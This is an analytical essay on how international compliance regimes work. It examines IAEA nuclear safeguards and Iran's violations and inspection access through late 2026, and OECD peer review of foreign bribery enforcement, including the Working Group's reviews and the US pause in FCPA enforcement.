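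For a country without the broader conclusion, the agency will usually say at most that declared material has stayed in peaceful use, and it says less if it can't check that. According to the EU's statement, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several facilities in Iran, or about countries that still use an outdated agreement for states with very little nuclear material. This reporting is much more informative than the 1986 statement, which gave one general reassurance about all material under safeguards.

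Even the broader conclusion means only that the agency looked and found nothing. Its value depends on how likely the agency is to find a secret programme, which nobody knows. Inspectors can estimate their chance of noticing 8 kg missing from a declared store, but they cannot do the same for a workshop that may not exist. The old system was easier to assess because it had a narrower task. Carlson and colleagues say that there is "no simple instrument or metric" for how effective safeguards are today.

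### The objection to judging whole countries

Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion, it can inspect a country less. If it is satisfied that the country has no secret reprocessing plant, for example, checking used reactor fuel is less urgent, because nobody there could quickly extract the plutonium. Under the arrangements Hooper described, the detection deadline for plutonium in used fuel rose from three months to a year. Rockwood says inspections of an ordinary power reactor could fall from four a year to one.

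In the mid-2000s, the IAEA began extending this approach, which it called the "state-level concept", to all countries with safeguards agreements. It would plan inspections around a country's whole nuclear programme and the ways that country might acquire a weapon, rather than apply the same checklist to every reactor of the same type.

Russia objected in 2012, and some other countries shared its concerns. They feared that the agency would make political and subjective judgements about countries. They also complained that it hadn't defined terms such as "safeguards-relevant information", and that its staff were going ahead without approval from the governments on its board. Rockwood found Russia's motives unclear. As a recognised nuclear power, Russia doesn't have a comprehensive agreement, and it had supported the earlier reforms.

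The concern about fairness is reasonable whatever Russia's motives. Under the old rules, two countries with identical reactors could expect much the same inspections. Now one may get more because of what analysts think of the rest of its programme. Some of their information may come from foreign intelligence, which only a few governments collect on any scale and which they can share selectively.

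Rockwood replies that the state-level concept was a new name for what the agency had been doing for years, with its members' knowledge. She says that its authority to look for undeclared material comes from the comprehensive agreements themselves, and that the board confirmed this several times between 1991 and 1993, before the Protocol was drafted. The Protocol gave the agency better tools for a job it already had. Some critics accepted that the agency could follow up signs of secret work but denied that it could go looking for them. Rockwood calls this disingenuous, since an agency that doesn't look is unlikely to find anything. She cites Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, who in 1995 drew a comparison with a man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

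I think Rockwood is right about the law, but that doesn't fully answer the complaint about fairness. An agency can have the legal right to look for secret plants and still look harder in countries that its most powerful members dislike. The agency's record in Iraq in 2003 answers that worry better. The United States was claiming that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but inspectors reported no sign of this, and they were right. This shows that the agency can reach a judgement about a whole country without adopting the view of its most powerful member, though one case doesn't prove that it is always independent, and inspectors in Iraq had much broader access than usual.

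The old system was also less equal than it looked. It applied the same rules to every country's declared material, so inspectors checked all the material in honest countries but only part of Iraq's, because Iraq had not declared the rest.

The dispute ended in a compromise in 2014. The agency continued to use the state-level concept, but its members passed a resolution that required it to stay strictly within existing safeguards agreements and to consult each country about its inspection plan. Rockwood had feared a much worse outcome, in which a country such as Iran, with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol in force, could stop the agency from investigating signs of undeclared work.

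## Iran since 2002: violations found, compliance not restored

Inspectors missed a weapons programme in Iraq, but in Iran the IAEA has documented a good deal of hidden nuclear work since an exile group exposed some of it in 2002. The Iranian case therefore shows what happens after a violation is found. More than 20 years later, Iran is still in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the agency can no longer say where Iran's enriched uranium is.

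The IAEA's staff detect violations, the governments on its board judge whether they amount to "non-compliance", and the UN Security Council can enforce the rules. Individual governments can also apply pressure.

### The first investigation and the 2015 deal

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to produce heavy water, which is useful for reactors that make plutonium. Inspectors followed up, and by November 2003 the agency had reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work and plutonium separation experiments for years.

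The board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance. For most of that time, Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had suspended enrichment and begun to apply the Additional Protocol without ratifying it. The finding came a month after Iran resumed converting uranium. In February 2006 the board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and cooperate with the agency. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran did not comply, and the Council responded with a series of sanctions.

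Iran kept enriching uranium and built a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which it disclosed in 2009, days before Western leaders exposed it.

A 2015 deal achieved more. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of it, in return for sanctions relief. It also resumed applying the Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying the Protocol and monitoring the deal at €10.4 million a year, which is very little for that much information. The agency's reports showed Iran keeping to the main limits until well after May 2018, when the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions.

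### From the US withdrawal to the 2025 strikes

Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. That November, the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves* noted that President Rouhani called the breaches reversible and wanted economic benefits in return for undoing them. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Protocol and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. Two months later, it started enriching uranium to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons.

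Iran also stopped following the rule, introduced after Iraq, that countries must provide a nuclear facility's designs as soon as they decide to build it. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) says that Iran cannot drop this rule on its own, and that no other country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement has done so.

Inspectors also found uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates the start of this second major investigation to 2019. It eventually covered four locations. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the IAEA's May 2025 assessment presented clear evidence that Iran had violated its obligations, but no evidence of a current secret programme.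 Western officials suspect that the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, while Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

On 12 June 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with that investigation. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

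### What inspectors can reach in late 2026

The strikes in 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, but some inspections resumed in August. By 27 February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that had escaped damage. The other was in early construction and held no nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities.

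The next day, the United States and Israel attacked again. Technical talks had been due to start in Vienna that week. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes damage at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. Inspections stopped again. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June but visited no other sites, and over the summer they had no access anywhere.

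In the latest account, from the board's November meeting, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr. The agency had already lost access to the bombed facilities, so because of the 2026 war it has now also lost access to nearly all the undamaged ones. Bushehr is a power station that runs on Russian fuel, and it worries other governments much less than the enrichment plants do.

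The agency now knows very little about Iran's enriched uranium. Just before the first strikes, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, and it had verified all but 8 kg. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency treats as enough for one weapon. Iran hasn't said what happened to the stock. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). That would be enough for about five weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they haven't checked it for almost 18 months.

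IAEA inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. In November the agency told member states that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stored highly enriched uranium. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

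No one outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has left. A think tank estimate in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) covers machines at three known sites. In 2021, inspectors lost the ability to monitor the workshops that make centrifuges, so Iran could have others in storage.

### Three years to a finding, then six

The two investigations moved at different speeds:

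| | First investigation | Second investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence appears | August 2002 | 2019 |
| Board finds non-compliance | September 2005, three years later | June 2025, six years later |
| Board reports Iran to the Security Council | February 2006, four months later | September 2026, 15 months later |
| Council responds with sanctions | December 2006, ten months later | Not so far |

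Detection worked best at declared facilities. Inspectors closely tracked the stock of uranium enriched to 60% until the bombing. According to Crisis Group, inspectors at Fordow noticed that Iran had substantially changed how the plant produced highly enriched uranium without telling them in advance.

The agency did much worse at finding undeclared work. Exiles revealed Natanz, Western intelligence found Fordow, and the second investigation began only after Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. If the traces do come from a programme that ended in 2003, inspectors found them about 16 years afterwards.

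Judgement was slow because neither the treaty nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance, as Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. This lets the board treat unusual cases sensibly, but also lets governments put off an awkward decision. When Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed reporting Iran to the Council in September 2026, they said that the board had postponed a mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran further chances (the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

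Waiting is sometimes reasonable. The board gained something by waiting during the first delay, because Iran suspended enrichment for long periods and gave inspectors extra access. During the second delay, Iran cut access and accumulated nearly all of the uranium that is now missing.

Enforcement has been weakest. The board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026, with eight abstentions, but two of the three opponents, Russia and China, can veto any new measure in the Security Council. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that at a Council meeting in October, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access. Iran had still not opened the bombed sites when the board met in November.

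Under the 2015 deal, a veto could not block the return of the old UN sanctions. Any of the remaining parties could bring them back unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But Iran, Russia and China deny that the restored sanctions are valid, and because Russia and China refuse to apply them, they are unlikely to hurt Iran as much as the originals did.

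The fastest consequence of the June 2025 finding was a military attack from outside the system. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the finding and used it to justify war. The Security Council had not authorised an attack, and Grossi had repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calls the strikes a major blow to verification as well as to Iran's programme. They wrecked plants that inspectors had been visiting, and afterwards no one could account for what had been inside.

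### Does criticism cost the agency access?

Iran has often answered the board by reducing access or expanding its programme:

| What the board did | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| February 2006: reported Iran to the Security Council | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month |
| June 2022: criticised Iran over the uranium traces | Removed 27 of the agency's cameras |
| November 2024: criticised Iran again | Announced an expansion of its programme the next day |
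| 12 June 2025: found Iran in non-compliance | Declared a new enrichment plant the same day |
| 20 November 2025: asked for information on Iran's uranium | Ended an agreement on resuming inspections the same day |

The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Iran sometimes made the link itself. Before the November 2025 vote, its mission in Vienna warned that a resolution would "unavoidably and adversely affect" cooperation (Iran Daily's *'Another major mistake'*).

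Some of these responses reduced access less than they seemed to. In September 2025, Grossi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared sites, and Iran ended it that November. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran had already called the agreement void and had done nothing to implement it. Inspectors visited five more undamaged facilities in the months after Iran ended it. The referral in September 2026 doesn't seem to have reduced access either, since inspectors returned to Bushehr that autumn after a summer with no inspections.

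The largest losses also had other causes. Iran's cuts in February 2021 followed the return of US sanctions and the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and the losses in 2025 and 2026 followed bombing.

A state can influence the board's judgment by threatening to reduce inspectors' access. In September 2021, Western governments dropped a planned resolution after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited Grossi to Tehran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. He went in November and afterwards told the board that his talks on the open questions had "proved inconclusive" (Grossi, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). Iran had avoided a formal rebuke by granting access that it could later withdraw. The deal may have been worth making, because inspectors learn more from cameras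 in a workshop than from a resolution. But if the board makes enough of these deals, other countries can no longer assume that it found nothing wrong when it doesn't pass a resolution.

By 2024 Iran was also barring some of the agency's enrichment experts from the inspection team, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi*. Safeguards agreements let a country object to individual inspectors, so Iran could weaken the team without refusing inspections.

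### Iran's legal position

On the day of the September 2026 vote, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not carry them out during a war (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He cited two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that can excuse a country when events make performance impossible or radically change the circumstances. He added that the agency had stopped inspections first, because it considered them unsafe.

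This is a serious argument about the bombed sites, where buildings may be unstable or contaminated. Both sides were also still exchanging strikes that week, and Iran may fear that telling inspectors where its uranium is would help its enemies choose targets.

It is a much weaker excuse for stopping almost everything. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr in June 2026 even though it had reported four attacks on that site in the months before, so it can arrange visits when it wants to. Its claim that it never suspended anything is hard to reconcile with the law it passed in July 2025. The agency says Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances or make cooperation depend on threats being removed, and the four Western governments say that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspections. International courts have also been reluctant to release countries from treaties because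 circumstances have changed.

Najafi also argues that the finding of non-compliance has no basis, because the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. But Article 19 of the agreement doesn't require a finding of diversion. It lets the board act when the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, and the board relied on it in June 2025. As in a FATF evaluation, a country can't expect to avoid an adverse finding by withholding evidence.

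His third argument is that the board closed the file on Iran's past activities in December 2015. It did, but inspectors later found the traces at sites Iran hadn't declared. A regime that could never reopen a closed file would reward countries for hiding things well.

Iran's foreign ministry has attributed the alleged non-compliance to the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't have caused the original finding, which concerned the uranium traces and came a day before the bombing began. The ministry's claim is partly true of the later dispute over access, which the attacks did create.

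### Did safeguards fail, or did governments?

Defenders of the agency can argue that safeguards worked. Inspectors confirmed and reported the violations, and warned for years about the growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Governments then delayed the findings, disagreed about sanctions, abandoned a deal that was working and bombed the sites under inspection, none of which an inspectorate could have prevented.

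Much of this is true, but it gives the inspectors too much credit for uncovering secret sites and treats governments as if they were outside the regime. The board is part of the IAEA, and the agency's founding statute provides for reports to the Security Council. If the system depends on governments acting on what inspectors find, their failure to act is a failure of the system too.

A harsher view is that safeguards are ineffective if their findings can't bring a country back into compliance and may lead to inspectors losing the access they have. In the 23 years since Iran signed the Additional Protocol, it has applied it for only about seven, while negotiating or benefiting from a deal. Findings and UN sanctions alone never achieved as much. North Korea's case supports the same conclusion, since it also refused inspections after the agency caught it breaking the rules.

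Safeguards are meant to keep countries from building nuclear weapons, and no public evidence shows that Iran has built one, even though its compliance was not restored. An American intelligence estimate in 2007 judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its secret work. If that is right, detection had its greatest effect two years before the board reached any formal finding. It would now be much harder for outsiders to know whether Iran had restarted the programme, because the agency can't check whether anyone is enriching the missing uranium further.

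## Foreign bribery: laws in every member country, convictions in some

Governments that are lenient on foreign bribery rarely need to hide their activities or shut inspectors out, as Iran did with its nuclear work. They pass the law, answer the questionnaire and welcome the reviewers, but prosecute hardly anyone.

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention took effect in February 1999. Each party promises to criminalize bribing a foreign official to win business, to hold companies as well as individuals liable, and to help other parties' investigators. The Convention covers those who pay bribes but not the officials who take them. Its 46 parties are the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru, Romania, Russia and South Africa. China and India haven't joined.

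### Why each country would rather leave it to the others

Before the Convention, only the United States policed foreign bribery by its own companies, under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977. Many European governments tolerated foreign bribes and gave companies tax relief on them. The United States spent years lobbying for a treaty that would hold all countries' exporters to the same rule.

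Suppose companies from two countries, A and B, compete for contracts worth $100 million in profit, and bribes cost each side that pays them $10 million. With invented numbers, the profits in millions might look like this:

| | B prosecutes its bribers | B spares them |
|---|---|---|
| A prosecutes its bribers | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| A spares them | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Whatever B does, A's companies earn $20 million more if A doesn't prosecute them for bribery, and the same is true for B. If both governments reason this way, each country's companies earn $40 million instead of $50 million. The people of the country buying the bridge probably lose more than either A or B, since they pay for the bribes and may get a worse bridge.

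In Downs and colleagues' tariff model, a country could answer cheating by raising its own tariffs again. The equivalent for foreign bribery would be to let its own companies bribe too, which would mostly harm people in a third country. Cheating is also hard to detect, because a country that protects its bribers and a country whose exporters are honest may both report no convictions.

The drafters anticipated the temptation, so Article 5 bars investigators and prosecutors from considering their country's economic interests, its relations with other governments or who the accused is.

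### Shorter visits, harder questions

The Working Group on Bribery, which brings together officials from the member countries, reviews every party in phases:

| Phase | Main question | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the country's laws meet the Convention's standard? | None |
| 2 | Does the country have the institutions to apply those laws, and does it apply them? | About a week |
| 3 (from 2009) | Has it fixed earlier problems, and is it bringing cases? | About three days |
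| 4 (from 2016) | What has enforcement produced, and which recommendations are still open? | Two to four days |

A country must act adequately on one phase's recommendations before moving to the next, and the group can make it repeat a phase, sometimes twice.

The order is sensible, but the visits have become shorter as the questions have become harder, and it takes some investigation to find out why a prosecutor dropped a case. Reviewers have other sources, including a questionnaire, their own research and submissions from outsiders. At the group's four meetings a year, delegates can also ask a colleague why his country hasn't followed up a particular allegation.

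The reviewed country can't veto the report. Members adopt it by "consensus minus one", as the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page calls it, and the country can only insist that the report include its views.

The reviewed country still has some influence. It helps choose the two countries that lead the review, it needn't disclose information that its own laws protect, and it can stop the OECD from publishing outsiders' submissions. Every other member has to agree to the report, so a determined ally could in principle delay it.

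Two years later, the country reports on what it has done. If it has done too little, the group can respond with measures ranging from a letter to the minister to a mission of senior officials (OECD 2024). It can also warn publicly that businesses may need to take extra care with companies from that country. This warning is the measure closest to FATF's grey list, because it relies on businesses to impose the penalty.

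The group regularly uses the softer measures. According to the record of its March 2025 meeting (OECD, 2025), Slovenia had just received a mission and expressed political commitment to changing its laws. Mexico presented an action plan but had no foreign bribery investigations.

### 752 people, 315 companies and 16 blanks

According to OECD data published in January 2026, the parties convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings between 1999 and the end of 2024. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a criminal, civil or administrative sanction. At the end of 2021, the figure was 17 of 44, so little changed in three years.

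The OECD calls enforcement steady but uneven. "Steady" overstates the record for individuals, since new criminal sanctions against them fell from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards. Sanctions against companies rose from about 12 a year to 17. The OECD links this increase to settlements such as deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend charges on condition that a company pays and reforms.

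A few countries did most of the work. The OECD (2022) gave these totals for criminal sanctions up to the end of 2021:

| Party | Share of world exports | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 122 | 155 |
| Germany | 7.3% | 354 | 12 |
| France | 3.2% | 23 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 3.1% | 25 | 16 |
| Switzerland | 2.1% | 14 | 12 |
| *Other 39 parties* | *39.3%* | *149* | *46* |
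| *All 44* | *64.0%* | *687* | *264* |

The United States alone accounts for 59% of the companies. The other 43 parties together sanctioned fewer than five companies a year.

Germany's 354 individuals are more than half the total, but that number includes people whose cases ended after they met a condition such as paying money to a charity. Some of those cases concerned related offences rather than foreign bribery. Germany also changed its counting method for cases from 2017 onwards, so its older and newer figures aren't comparable.

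A country with no sanctions may still have prosecuted people. Finland had imposed no criminal sanctions by the end of 2021, but its courts had acquitted 18 individuals and four companies, so its prosecutors had clearly tried. Ireland had no sanctions and no acquittals, despite exporting more than Switzerland. This doesn't prove neglect, because some exports involve much less contact with foreign officials than others, but it would be surprising if nobody in Ireland had ever done anything worth prosecuting.

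The latest independent grading is *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022), by the anti-corruption campaign group Transparency International. It scores 47 large exporters, including four outside the Convention, on their investigations, charges and sanctions over the previous four years. It put only the United States and Switzerland in the top category, "active" enforcement. It rated seven countries "moderate" and the other 38 lower. Transparency International had rated seven countries active in 2018 and four in *World’s largest exporters fail to punish bribery in foreign markets* (2020).

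The pandemic explains some of the decline, but in many countries the decline began earlier. Grades depend on recent activity, and the standard is higher for bigger exporters, so Germany was graded only moderate despite having imposed many sanctions. Latvia got the same grade after sanctioning one company.

Transparency International campaigns for tougher enforcement, so it has little reason to be lenient. Its grades are now four years old, and like the OECD's data, they measure what prosecutors do. Neither source shows whether companies pay fewer bribes, because nobody has a good enough measure of foreign bribery.

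### Britain drops the BAE case

In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office stopped investigating whether the arms company BAE Systems had paid bribes to win contracts with Saudi Arabia. The government explained that Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids giving weight to relations with another state but doesn't mention national security, so Britain and its critics could both cite it. The High Court ruled the decision unlawful in April 2008, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that ruling in July.

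Other members of the Working Group objected within weeks and later put Britain through an extra review. In their October 2008 report, they criticised Britain for failing to modernise its bribery laws, one of which dated from 1889, and warned that commercial partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. The Act makes a company liable for failing to prevent bribery by people acting for it, unless it had adequate procedures in place.

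The review did not get the investigation reopened. In 2010, BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery programme, and it paid a $400 million fine.

The evidence that the review influenced the law is stronger. Official advisers had recommended replacing the old statutes in 1998, and a draft bill failed in 2003, so ministers had known about the problem for years without treating it as urgent. Delegates to the Working Group have since said that the threat to British companies changed that. They have an interest in believing this, and the scandal was putting pressure on ministers anyway. The scandal probably gave the government a reason to act, and the reviews, which were already criticising the old laws before the scandal, probably made it harder for the government to settle for a minor change.

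The new law didn't ensure that Britain brought cases steadily. By the end of 2021 Britain had one of the better records in the group. A year later, Transparency International UK announced in *Report finds just two of world’s 47 biggest exporters actively enforce* (2022) that the country had dropped out of the active category for the first time. In May 2026 Britain reached its first deferred prosecution agreement for foreign bribery in five years.

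### Belgium's better law and Italy's awkward one

Belgium also improved its law, but its results were worse. Between its reviews in 2013 and 2025, it gave prosecutors more time to bring cases, widened corporate liability, protected whistleblowers and removed obstacles to prosecuting corruption abroad. In that time, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD*, Belgian courts convicted five individuals of foreign bribery, and no company was sanctioned.

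Belgium seems to lack both the capacity and the will to enforce its foreign bribery law. The OECD found that its anti-corruption agencies were short of money and staff, but Belgium is a rich country and could choose to hire more investigators. It also adopted a new penal code that reduced penalties for companies, which a staff shortage doesn't explain. Both threats and advice might therefore be needed.

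Belgium's prosecutors have also lost many cases. From 1999 to the end of 2021, Belgium acquitted 16 individuals and five companies and sanctioned eight individuals and two companies. More staff might help if investigators are bringing weak cases because they lack time to build better ones.

In Italy, the law itself gets in the way. National Law Review's *Italy’s Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (2025) describes several obstacles that the Working Group has criticised:

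- Prosecutors must prove that the payment was illegal in the country where it took place, as well as in Italy.
- Courts systematically reject circumstantial evidence, which is often all there is when both sides want to keep a payment secret.
- Preliminary investigations have to finish within six months, sometimes before other countries have answered requests for evidence.
- The time limit for cases against companies is five years, compared with 15 for individuals.

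Despite all this, Italy was once fairly active, with 90 investigations and 22 convictions between 2011 and 2022. In the next two years, it opened one investigation and secured four convictions. By then it had fully carried out 18 of the 48 recommendations it had received and had not carried out 23 at all. Spain did worse, having fully carried out 15 of 70 and not carried out 34 at all, according to National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025).

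The article on Italy claims that the United States brought almost all the successful cases there, which doesn't fit with 22 Italian convictions. Its comparison of penalties is more useful. Three American cases alone cost Italian companies over $512.5 million, while Italian fines would reach at most about €1.55 million even after a planned increase.

### What reviewers think of their own reviews

In 2015, 192 people received a survey on whether the Working Group's reviews make countries' behaviour visible, put pressure on them and help them learn. Sixty-six national delegates and eight OECD staff answered. Interviews with 15 delegates and two staff members between 2014 and 2020 addressed the same questions in more depth.

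| What respondents thought | Share |
|---|---|
| It would be hard to learn what other members are doing without the group | 84% |
| The group exerts peer pressure to a large extent or completely | 76% |
| The group exerts public pressure to a large extent or completely | 51% |
| Delegates feel under pressure to act on recommendations | 90% |
| Reports are accurate to a large extent or completely | 72% |

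Just under 70% also thought the group was good at promoting learning and cooperation between countries. They rated its technical assistance much lower.

The interviews show how the pressure works. Delegates see the same colleagues every three months and don't want to come back with nothing to report. They also need those colleagues' help with their own cases. Most of all, they dread a repeat evaluation, which ties up officials in several ministries. The threat of one has sometimes been enough to produce at least a minimal reform. Some delegates fight harder over the press release than over the report, presumably because more people will read the release.

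But the person who feels this pressure usually can't hire prosecutors or change the law. A justice ministry official may come home from Paris determined to act and find that the finance ministry has barely heard of the Working Group. One delegate told the government about a bad evaluation and got almost no reaction. The group can try to reach ministers through the press, but most voters don't care much about bribes paid in another country.

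Scandals can increase enforcement. Germany prosecuted far more foreign bribery after the Siemens affair, and one delegate thought another scandal of that size was the best hope for reform. Reviews are useful at such moments because they have already identified what needs fixing, and officials who already wanted reform can cite them when arguing with reluctant colleagues.

Learning helps too, particularly for countries that have never prosecuted a case, but new skills are of little use without money and staff. None of the interviewed delegates found the Convention's obligations unclear, which counts against ambiguity, one of Chayes and Chayes's explanations for non-compliance. Delegates complained of too few staff, but several also said foreign bribery was not a priority for their governments. As in Belgium, it's hard to separate the staff shortage from the low priority.

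The respondents are part of the process and have reasons to think well of it, and only 39% of those surveyed answered. The survey can't show whether the reviews caused any reform. But insiders would be more likely to exaggerate their influence than to understate it, so their admission that political will usually decides the outcome deserves some weight.

### The strongest enforcer steps back

The United States mostly enforced the rules for its own reasons, and it also pursued foreign companies that had a sufficient connection to the country. This changed the calculation in the table of invented profits, because a European company might still face a very large fine in America even if its own government took no action against it.

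Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues (2026) note in *FCPA Enforcement* that a 2019 report for the French government accused the United States of using the FCPA for economic warfare against mainly European companies. In February 2025, President Trump issued an order based on the opposite complaint, that enforcement was hurting American interests.

Trump's order paused FCPA enforcement. A few days earlier, his attorney general had told the Justice Department's foreign bribery unit to prioritise cases linked to drug cartels and other criminal organisations and to shift away from other cases (Paul, Weiss). The department issued new guidance in May and June, then dropped several pending cases and continued others, according to DLA Piper's *FCPA year in review* (2026). Trump had also criticised the law before his first term, but *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) notes that enforcement stayed robust during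 that term.

The pause seems to breach the Convention, even though every prosecutor has to set priorities and a government can reasonably decide that cartels matter most. According to the order's title, the pause is meant to "further American economic and national security", and Article 5 rules out economic interest as a reason for not prosecuting. A government that dropped a single case for that reason would clearly be in breach, and it's hard to see why a general pause would be better.

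Enforcement hasn't stopped completely. In November 2025 prosecutors announced a settlement with a subsidiary of the telecoms company Millicom over its activities in Guatemala, the first corporate deferred prosecution agreement under the FCPA since the pause (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). In March 2026 the United States and France jointly settled a case against a medical device company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2026* (2026).

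Some recent convictions come from cases that began years ago. In October 2026, a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America (Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026)). His employer had settled in 2012, and prosecutors had announced charges against him in 2013. Old cases like this will keep adding convictions to the statistics for years, whatever the government does now.

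Nicola Bonucci, formerly the OECD's director for legal affairs, and the lawyer Juliana Maia Daniel write in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (2026) that the United States has visibly reduced its caseload and its engagement with the Working Group. They think the whole system rested on an unstated assumption that one member would always set the pace.

If so, peer review may have got credit for compliance that was partly due to American prosecutors. The OECD found that many Belgian companies act against bribery only under pressure from foreign regulators. When that pressure weakens, the Belgian government has to replace it, and it has shown little sign of doing so. Other governments also lose an argument for prosecuting their own companies, since they can no longer say that the Americans will do it if they don't.

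The retreat also affects cases that span several countries. In 2008, Germany and the United States announced parallel settlements with Siemens (anticor.world, *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases*, 2026). Since then, prosecutors have increasingly divided up the penalties in large cases, usually with one authority coordinating the deal. Bonucci and Daniel say that nobody yet knows how well these settlements will work without a coordinating authority.

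Other countries may take over some of the work. Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint task force in March 2025, but it can't bring cases, and its members still have to send each other formal requests for evidence. The cases they bring separately are more encouraging. France reached a settlement coordinated with Estonia and Ukraine in late 2025, and Switzerland has continued to punish companies.

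China, which is not a party to the Convention, published a draft law in August 2026 that covers bribes its companies pay abroad. Morrison Foerster's *China’s Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) says the law would require companies to report suspected violations. It would also prohibit helping foreign governments enforce their anti-corruption laws in China, although other Chinese laws already prohibit this.

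It isn't clear what the Working Group can do about the United States beyond publishing a critical report, which no country can veto. A public warning about American companies seems much less likely to work than the one about British companies did, for the same reason that grey-listing the United States would probably have little effect.

### What should the next round look at?

The Working Group is now designing Phase 5. Its public survey in spring 2026 drew 99 responses, and on 24 June it met 48 people from business, universities, civil society and the professions (OECD (2026)). Bonucci and Daniel took part and have described their own proposals and the discussion.

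One proposal is for Phase 5 to concentrate on results, such as how long investigations take and how much money prosecutors recover. Most members now have adequate laws, so rereading statutes tells reviewers less than it used to. This approach is generally reasonable, but reviewers still need to read the statutes. Italy outlawed foreign bribery years ago, and details of its law still help explain why so few people go to prison under it.

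One disagreement is over whether countries with good records should get lighter reviews. Tailoring reviews to each country has broad support, and lighter reviews appeal to governments tired of the process. Several members complained of fatigue from overlapping reviews by different organisations, and the group is short of money. Bonucci and Daniel warn against choosing countries for lighter reviews by reputation, because a strong enforcer can retreat quickly. In 2022, any ranking by reputation would have put the United States near the top of the list. They would instead look at whether a country's enforcement is currently rising or falling.

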